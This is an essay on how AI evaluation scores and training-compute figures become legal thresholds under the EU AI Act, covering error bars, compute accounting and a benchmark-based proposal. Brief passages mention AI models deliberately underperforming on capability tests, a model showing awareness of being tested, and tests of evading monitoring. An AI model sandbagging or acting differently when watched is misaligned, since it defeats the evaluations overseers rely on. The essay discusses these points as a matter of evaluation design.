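# What gets lost when AI evaluation results become regulatory thresholds

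## How a test result becomes a legal category

Regulators, AI companies and standards bodies increasingly attach duties to what an AI model can do. The developer of a sufficiently capable model may have to test it further, protect it against theft, report on it to an authority or hold back its release. Developers train models instead of programming skills into them, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that they do not know what a system will be capable of until they test it, and sometimes not even then. The evidence therefore comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what testers can get it to do. Thresholds determine when the duties apply. A threshold is a line on a scale, and crossing it changes what the developer must do.

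Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these classifications by evaluating models, restricting their access to the EU market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

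### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one.

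The score on those word problems is a proxy, a quantity people measure because it is easier to measure than the one that matters. A landlord also uses a proxy when he asks for payslips to judge whether a tenant will pay next year's rent.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, time and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A model that gets one attempt and no software tools will score below what it can do, like a pupil who sits a mathematics exam in ten minutes without a calculator.

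A confidence interval is a range of values that are plausible given the data and the amount and kind of testing. A pollster who finds 40% support for a party among 1,000 voters will usually add that the figure could be off by about three points either way.

### From test to duty

Suppose a regulator worries that AI models could help people break into computer networks. Testers put 100 questions on the subject to a model, and it answers 50 of them correctly. For that result to have legal effect, people have to take several steps, and information can be lost at each one. They score the test, infer a capability from the score ("this model has intermediate hacking skills"), and infer a risk from the capability ("releasing it would make serious attacks more likely"). They then use the risk claim to place the model in a category that carries a legal duty. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*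 (2026) describes a similar process, which starts with questions about what could go wrong, moves through test requirements and repeated runs to pass/fail signals and failure rates, and ends with a decision to deploy or block.

The first information to be lost is how the test was run. A score of "50 out of 100" does not show which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, or whether its safety training led it to refuse questions it could have answered. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure for an existing model. Testers assess the ways it could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and take some action, such as withholding release, if it can. This procedure relies on the assumption that if testers cannot get a good performance out of the model, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. The assumption fails if the testers' elicitation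 is weak or the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify the assumption for misuse by outsiders, though perhaps only if they get more access than the public does, for instance to a version without safety training. They see no clear way at present to justify it for harm that a model might cause acting on its own.

Error bars tend to be the next thing lost. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found them noticeably absent from traditional question-and-answer tests. Bean and colleagues' review, for which 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission is odd, since the arithmetic is easy, and it is one of the more fixable losses in the chain. NIST, the US standards institute, has since demonstrated more refined statistical models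 on results from 22 frontier AI models and three common benchmarks.

A claim about capability also merges abilities that may differ. Of the benchmarks in the review that defined what they measured, 61.2% defined it as a composite of several parts, and a single score can hide that a model is strong on one part and weak on another. "Hacking skill", for example, might cover finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection. Two models could each get 50 answers right, one only on questions about finding flaws and the other with middling results on all three parts. Two tests with the same label may also disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compared how different tests ranked the same models and found that safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept often correlated only weakly. A regulator's choice of benchmark therefore partly determines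 which models will look safe.

Inferring risk from capability leaves out the context of use. Risk usually means the likelihood and severity of a harm, and both depend on who has access to the model, what safeguards surround it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Regulators and companies work with capability anyway because, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), it is easier to evaluate than risk. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review used complete real-world tasks, so test results include little of the missing context. Even a figure from real use may not be enough. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals with the same diagnostic system. At one, clinicians use it where they find it helpful, with no comparison group and no systematic record of when doctors overrule it, so the observed accuracy is the only evidence.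 The same accuracy at the other hospital, which keeps better records, could justify a different decision.

Disagreement among experts tends to disappear when a test result becomes a legal category. If three of five specialists think a model belongs in the higher tier, the official record may show only the tier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model, which is a demanding standard. When pairs of reviewers in the benchmark study independently coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they were only describing how a test worked. Judging whether a model is dangerous is presumably harder.

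The legal category also omits how far a result is from the threshold, so the same duties apply to a model just over it and a model far over it.

Little guidance covers the middle of this chain, where test results are interpreted. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results and red-teaming from its scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent testing practices as "only beginning to emerge".

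### Why legislators draw lines anyway

A regulator might therefore prefer to judge each model as a whole. Legal scholars have long studied this choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard in the legal sense, which is different from an engineering standard. Kaplow (1992) analysed the costs of each in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody must work out their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people who must guess how the law applies to them and for the court or agency that must decide. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

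All of this applies to AI too. A developer can plan a training run or a release around a published threshold, and two developers with the same result get the same treatment, regardless of their lawyers or their standing with the regulator. An agency with few technical staff can check a number faster than it can assess a 200-page argument about risk, and a fine based on a number is easier to defend in court. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so saving effort on each decision matters less than it does on the roads, and predictability and equal treatment probably matter more.

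A rule with a fixed threshold covers some cases it should leave alone and misses some it should catch. A speed limit, for example, applies to a careful driver on an empty road at noon, while an exhausted driver can obey it and still be dangerous. With AI, the measurement itself may also be wrong. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that rules built on benchmark scores assume that the scores track underlying ability, and that a model could win approval on a test that nearly every model now passes, or whose questions leaked into its training data, while its real abilities and risks were quite different from what its score suggested. This is a strong argument against relying on a bad test, but a weaker one against thresholds in general, since an official who decides case by case will often use the same scores.

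### Where the lines are

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, sorts AI systems by use and general-purpose models, which have no single use, by capability. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for systems, from nine banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, down to minimal or no risk. The most capable general-purpose models are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and carry extra duties. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) passes a set figure.

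Companies set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies that specify which safeguards each model capability triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines as predefined capabilities at which a developer considers additional safety measures necessary. Many arrange these in risk tiers, ordered levels that each have their own required safeguards or decisions. The company that sets the thresholds usually also runs the tests and judges the results.

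Standards bodies can specify more technical details, such as how to run a test, how to report an error rate, or what acceptance criterion to apply (the condition under which a remaining risk or error rate counts as tolerable). In Europe, the committees CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards for the Act, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. NIST's guidance in the United States is voluntary.

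### A score of 50 and a line at 55

Suppose the law requires extra safeguards for models that score 55 or higher. The earlier model, which answered 50 of 100 questions, needs none if we take its score at face value.

What the regulator cares about, however, is the model's true rate, the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar questions. The usual formula for the uncertainty takes the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, which is 0.05, and goes 1.96 times that distance in each direction. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 40% to about 60%, with the line well inside it. (The formula is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that a model with every answer right gets an interval of zero width, as if there were no doubt left.)

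The interval's "95%" means that over many repetitions of the test, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval does not give the probability that this particular model's true rate is above 55%, which also depends on what rates seemed likely before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, then after S correct answers out of N the probabilities follow a curve written Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). Here that is Beta(51, 51), which is centred on 50% and gives a probability of about 16% that the true rate is above 55%. A different starting assumption, such as one based on a sister model's score of 65, would give a different probability.

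Is 16% enough to act on? That depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, which is to impose the safeguards on a model that is really below the line, and let L be the cost of a miss, which is to leave alone a model that is really above it. Let p be the chance that the model is above. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not acting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

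p > C / (C + L)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/10. The regulator should act at any chance above 10%, and 16% is above it, so a score below the line justifies the safeguards. (If the safeguards cost C even when they turn out to be needed, the trigger is C/L, or about 11%, and the decision is the same.)

Setting a bare line at 55 also answers the same question, perhaps unintentionally. A model that scores exactly 55 has roughly an even chance of truly being above the line, so 55 is the right trigger only for someone who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If misses are nine times as bad, the score that should trigger action on this test is 49. The six-point difference is a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the score that triggers action and the score thought dangerous. Industry has handled product measurements this way for years.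 ISO/IEC (2012), a guide to measurement uncertainty in conformity checks, explains how to set acceptance limits that balance the "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad item against the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good one.

The size of the test matters as much as the costs. If the model had answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, its score would still be 50%, but the chance of a true rate above 55% would be under 0.1%, and the regulator should not act. The 16% reflects only chance variation in which questions were on the test. If better tools would have added five points to the score, the chance rises to about one half. No formula supplies that correction, which requires knowing how hard the testers tried to raise the score.

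Nobody knows C and L, and the parties will fight over them because the developer bears most of C and the public most of L. A bare line does not avoid this problem, because it fixes a ratio between the two without stating it. Nor does the rule require case-by-case judgement. A regulator could settle C, L and the size of the test once, publish 49 as the line, and keep the predictability and low cost of a bright line. But unless it publishes its reasoning alongside the number, a developer cannot tell how much of the 49 is an estimate of danger and how much is a judgement about which mistake is worse.

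## What a training-compute threshold leaves out

The EU AI Act's numerical threshold for the most capable general-purpose models is set in training compute. A developer can work out which side of it a model falls on without testing the model, so weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance and missing error bars don't affect the classification. But compute is only an input to the finished model, whose capabilities are what the law is meant to address.

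### Article 51

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act calls for suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, to establish high-impact capabilities, and researchers advising the Commission have proposed a benchmark-based test. For now, classification relies mostly on training compute. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

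The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how providers can contest the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies allocate their chips before a large training run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute beforehand. In the notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

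Since August 2025, the Commission has been able to add a model below 10^25 to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. In principle, this power covers much of what the compute figure misses, but somebody has to notice the model first, and a developer who stays below the threshold has no duty to report it.

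Article 51 also lets the Commission change the figure, or add benchmarks to it, through delegated acts (secondary legislation) when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

The Commission also uses compute to set a lower threshold. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The guidelines exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, but a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

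American rules have used a threshold ten times the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on frontier developers, also use 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

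### How a developer arrives at the number

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, usually a word or part of one. For every token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The Commission cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for this formula.

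Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under the American one.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips achieved half their peak, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35%, the same records would give about 4.6 × 10^23.

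The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 0.9 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from 0.63 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^25, which is on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The same uncertainty affects any reported figure between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use, but it does not have to notify the Commission merely because the error range crosses 10^25, so the threshold has no safety margin, like the bare line at 55 in the earlier example.

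This is probably the least serious of the threshold's problems. The provider has to document its assumptions and uncertainties, so the information the classification omits is still in the provider's files. Few models will land in such a narrow band by accident, though a developer who wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to aim just below the threshold.

### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, gives the fullest defence of using training compute as a threshold. It lists four advantages. Compute has historically tracked capability. Developers can estimate it before training and know it before release. Outsiders can check it, in some cases without seeing trade secrets, because the companies that rent out the chips have their own records. Compute also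 tracks cost, so the burden falls on firms that can afford it. The study concludes that other metrics do worse on these criteria.

A regulator can act on compute months before it can act on a test score, which exists only once there is a model to test. By then the developer may already be using the model internally, or someone may have stolen it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, needs scarce chips and energy that governments can track. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between a training run's size and its results, also let governments predict roughly what a planned run will produce.

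Compute can be useful to regulators even if it is a poor measure of danger. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine more closely. Lennart Heim, a co-author of that study, had argued similarly with Leonie Koessler in 2024 that compute should serve as an initial filter but should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. Article 51 only partly fits this role. Crossing the threshold triggers duties before any official has looked at the model, but several of those duties (testing the model, assessing its risks, reporting serious incidents) are themselves forms of closer examination.

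Outsiders can check a training-compute figure more easily in principle than in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on companies' own reports and had no independent technical means of verifying them. The chip-hours, power draw and network use that cloud companies already record for billing could support such checks. Researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against a customer who disguises the workload, and billing records do not cover a company's own data centres. Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. For now, the Commission can compare a provider's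 hardware estimate with its formula estimate and ask questions if they differ.

### What the count leaves out

The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, so someone has to decide what counts toward the total. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and generating private synthetic data, even data the provider later discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

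One of the large exclusions is compute used for exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. A company could use several times 10^25 FLOP on experiments, discover a way to train with much less compute, and count only the training run that uses the new method. This exclusion is hard to avoid because no one could apportion a laboratory's research among its models.

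The threshold also leaves out the parent's training in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger parent. Suppose a parent has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which by the formula took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24. If the parent generated 1 trillion of those tokens, that took about 2 × 10^24 more (two operations per parameter per token, since the parent is only predicting), which counts towards the student's total if the data stay private. The total is then 8 × 10^24, below the threshold of 10^25, even though the student inherits abilities from a training run that used twelve times the threshold. The parent is itself subject to the Act if its developer places it on the EU market. The Commission also treats later development by the same provider as part of one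 model's lifecycle, which may bring some in-house students back into the class, so the gap is clearest when the parent and the student belong to different companies.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to retrain it without counting as the provider of the result, even though a new model trained with the same amount of compute would be over the threshold.

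If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute, and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the trigger becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Two companies doing identical work could face different duties because one original developer published its figures and the other did not. The rule can also let a model pass 10^25 in stages. A base model at 8 × 10^24 plus a modification of 2.5 × 10^24 comes to 1.05 × 10^25, yet the modification uses less than a third of the original's compute. The one-third figure is indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a modification had changed the model significantly. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third.

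A training-compute threshold also leaves out inference, the running of a finished model. Models often do better on hard problems if they reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys threshold rules and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference compute. In the paper's illustrative example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 FLOP of training in a model that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. The saving surely varies between tasks. The user pays for the extra computation every time, which gives some protection against large-scale misuse by making it expensive, but little against a single well-funded attack.

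Erben and colleagues concede much of this, saying that inference compute, synthetic data and frequent model updates have weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability. Sara Hooker, in Ansari's summary, goes further, arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, which would mean that more compute sometimes brings less risk. If she is right, compute is a doubtful filter as well as a poor measure of risk. The evidence seems to support the milder view that compute still separates the largest models from small ones but is a poor way to rank models of similar size.

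### Sixfold a year

Even if compute is measured perfectly, a fixed threshold corresponds to a changing level of ability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4.6 × 10^22 after three years. A model as capable as one that now triggers the systemic-risk presumption would then need less than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's compute criterion for a general-purpose model.

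The same rate puts the 30% error allowance in proportion. It is worth less than two months of algorithmic progress.

The extrapolation's weakest assumption is probably that efficiency gains carry over to small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or even do harm at small scale, and become useful only as training grows. In his invented example, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If researchers measure progress on large runs, a developer who shrinks the run by a factor of 200 would lose part of the gain, which suggests that the estimate of 5 × 10^22 FLOP is too low.

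The calculation also assumes that the pace continues for three years, that the benchmarks behind the sixfold estimate measure the abilities a regulator cares about, and that whoever trains the small model has access to the best methods, which companies increasingly keep to themselves. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. With gains of only threefold a year, the equivalent of 10^25 would still fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years.

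### Anthropic's figures

The Commission cites a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, for its formula. In December 2026 Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. According to 机器之心, he explained that algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capability, so total training compute has become a poor guide to it. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it.

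In a forum discussion the next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figures reportedly include the later stages of training and worried about what they meant for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. The statement covers only "most" models, and the

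 largest are the ones a regulator would care about most. The disclosure also doesn't show whether any frontier model falls below the European threshold of 10^25, since a run of 9 × 10^25 is under 10^26 but nine times the European threshold. It is therefore strong evidence against relying on 10^26 alone, but much weaker evidence about 10^25.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mainly discusses a different proxy, pretraining loss. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

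The first thing a training-compute threshold leaves out is what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

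A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, in Anthropic's own data, three successive Sonnet models had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse with almost no downside. They could, for example, alter the learning rate near the end of a run without weakening the final product, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A company could look worse on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying to its auditors. Under the EU guidelines, a company can also lower its official compute total by moving spending from the main run into distillation or exploratory research, which may even save it money.

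The third is that, as a side effect, laboratories that cannot do more pretraining may apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Training compute is a better measure than loss in this respect, because the European total counts reinforcement learning and pretraining equally.

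Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with measures of capability after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much humans remain involved. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to employees'. A company might also wait some number of days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, to leave time for evaluation. These ideas are meant for laboratories that want to control their own pace, and a legislator could not copy them directly into a statute. A combined index would have the weaknesses of its benchmarks, and the speedup of AI research is much harder to measure than FLOP. Anthropic would also be subject to any such scheme, which is a reason to check its data independently. In this case,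 though, its disclosure strengthens the argument for regulating more of its models.

### Which way the line should move

Developers seldom publish their compute, so counts of the models above 10^25 rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above that threshold by June 2025, and the number has presumably grown since. The count is rough because it includes models that newer ones have overtaken, and Anthropic now says outsiders have tended to overestimate its compute. Still, the threshold already seems to cover more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

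According to Ansari's paper on hardware, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. They argue that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer advanced. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for the opposite change in the United States, lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25.

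The two positions differ partly because they serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as frontier runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above some dangerous level of ability should fall as algorithms improve. The AI Act's definition points to the first aim, and the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level. But a model does not become less dangerous because a better one appears. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when it might be far behind the frontier and cheap enough for many developers to reproduce.

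Even for the first aim, Kaplan's figures weaken the case for 10^26. That threshold would have removed the presumption from most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission could still designate them one by one, but it would lose the automatic notice that makes a compute threshold useful. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 also burdens providers of outdated models, who must either comply or prove that they should be exempt. That burden seems less serious than missing a frontier model, at least while the number of providers remains low.

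The Act has no formula for updating the 10^25 threshold and leaves the decision to the Commission. In September 2026, Ansari's survey of threshold rules still listed that figure as the one in force.

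## An EU proposal to turn benchmark scores into one threshold

Benchmarks test the finished model, so a threshold based on them would reflect gains from better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning that a compute total misses. The EU AI Act leaves room for such a threshold. According to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, benchmarks should supplement the compute figure, and both should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

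*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out what such a threshold could look like. Like the work on compute by Erben and colleagues, it was written for the Joint Research Centre. According to AI Watch (2025), a Commission website, the studies in the series were expected to inform policy under the Act. The proposal does not bind the Commission, and it leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

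The method is to run a model on several benchmarks, combine the results into one score and compare that score with a reference model's. Hobbhahn and colleagues published the scores of 33 models, so anyone can redo the calculation and see what happens to a model near the threshold.

### From four scores to one

The proposal's worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge with ten answer options per question. GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval tests programming.

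The proposal combines the scores using principal component analysis, which is easiest to picture with two benchmarks. Each model is a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its programming score on the vertical axis. Models that are good at one are usually good at the other, so the dots form a long cloud that slopes upwards. The analysis finds the line that runs along the cloud's longest direction. A model's position along that line is its first principal component, and its distance to one side of the line is its second. The method is the same with four benchmarks, except that the cloud has four dimensions.

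The calculation has two steps. For each benchmark, the authors subtract the average score and divide by a measure of how widely the 33 models' scores are spread. They then look for the four weights that make the weighted sum of these adjusted scores vary as much as possible from model to model (the squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the sum could grow without limit). Once the averages, spreads and weights are fixed, the whole procedure reduces to one formula, with each benchmark score written as a fraction:

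score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

The four multipliers look uneven mainly because the models' scores are more spread out on some benchmarks than on others. Scores are closest together on GPQA-diamond, so a one-point difference there counts for more. After the adjustment for spread, each benchmark carries between 23% and 26% of the total weight, and the authors note that a simple average would probably give much the same ranking.

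The proposal uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as its reference model. GPT-4o's score is 1.98 × 0.902 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 − 5.25, or about 0.98. The published figure is 0.99, and the difference comes from rounding the weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach that score. The table shows some of the models on either side of it.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
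|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

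The proposal describes GPT-4o as an arbitrary reference and suggests that, as of July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Neither is among the 33 models, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, is. With it as the reference, only two models would reach the threshold. The formula ranks the models, but the choice of reference determines how many of them carry duties. The proposal leaves that choice to the enforcement authority, to be made on legal, policy and risk grounds, which seems right to me only because no formula could make it.

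The procedure would require little extra work, since developers already run most of these benchmarks. Testing could also stop early for weak models. In the illustrative scheme, a model below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing, and the next step applies cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would need the full set of tests, which in the complete proposal adds SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, two tests of longer programming work with software tools. In a companion study, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend a similar order, with costly safety tests mainly for models that have passed a capability threshold.

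### What one dimension leaves out

The first component accounts for 69% of the variance in the 33 models' adjusted scores, and the next two account for 18% and 6%. The formula uses only the first, so almost a third of the variance has no effect on the models' classification.

A hypothetical model that matches o1-preview on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond but gets only 0.20 on mathematics and 0.65 on programming would have a combined score of about 0.96, just under the threshold. It would escape the classification even though it beats GPT-4o by 28 percentage points on difficult science questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues can reasonably defend this result, because they set out to measure general capability on the grounds that the Act's definition refers to the most advanced general-purpose models. But an official who sees only the 0.96 cannot tell this model from one that is mediocre on all four benchmarks.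 Recording the four scores alongside the combined one would solve this without extra testing.

The share of variance that the first component explains depends on the models and tests analysed. The method comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which analysed 77 models on a broader set of benchmarks. Its first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and its first three together explained about 97%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a larger collection of newer benchmarks, and its first component explained only about half of the variance. Its second component, which was borderline significant, separated models good at using software tools from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which clustered at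 one end of this second component.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Scores look about the same in either case, but the difference matters for a threshold because, if the second explanation is right, the correlation between abilities results from business decisions, and a developer can break it by building a specialized model.

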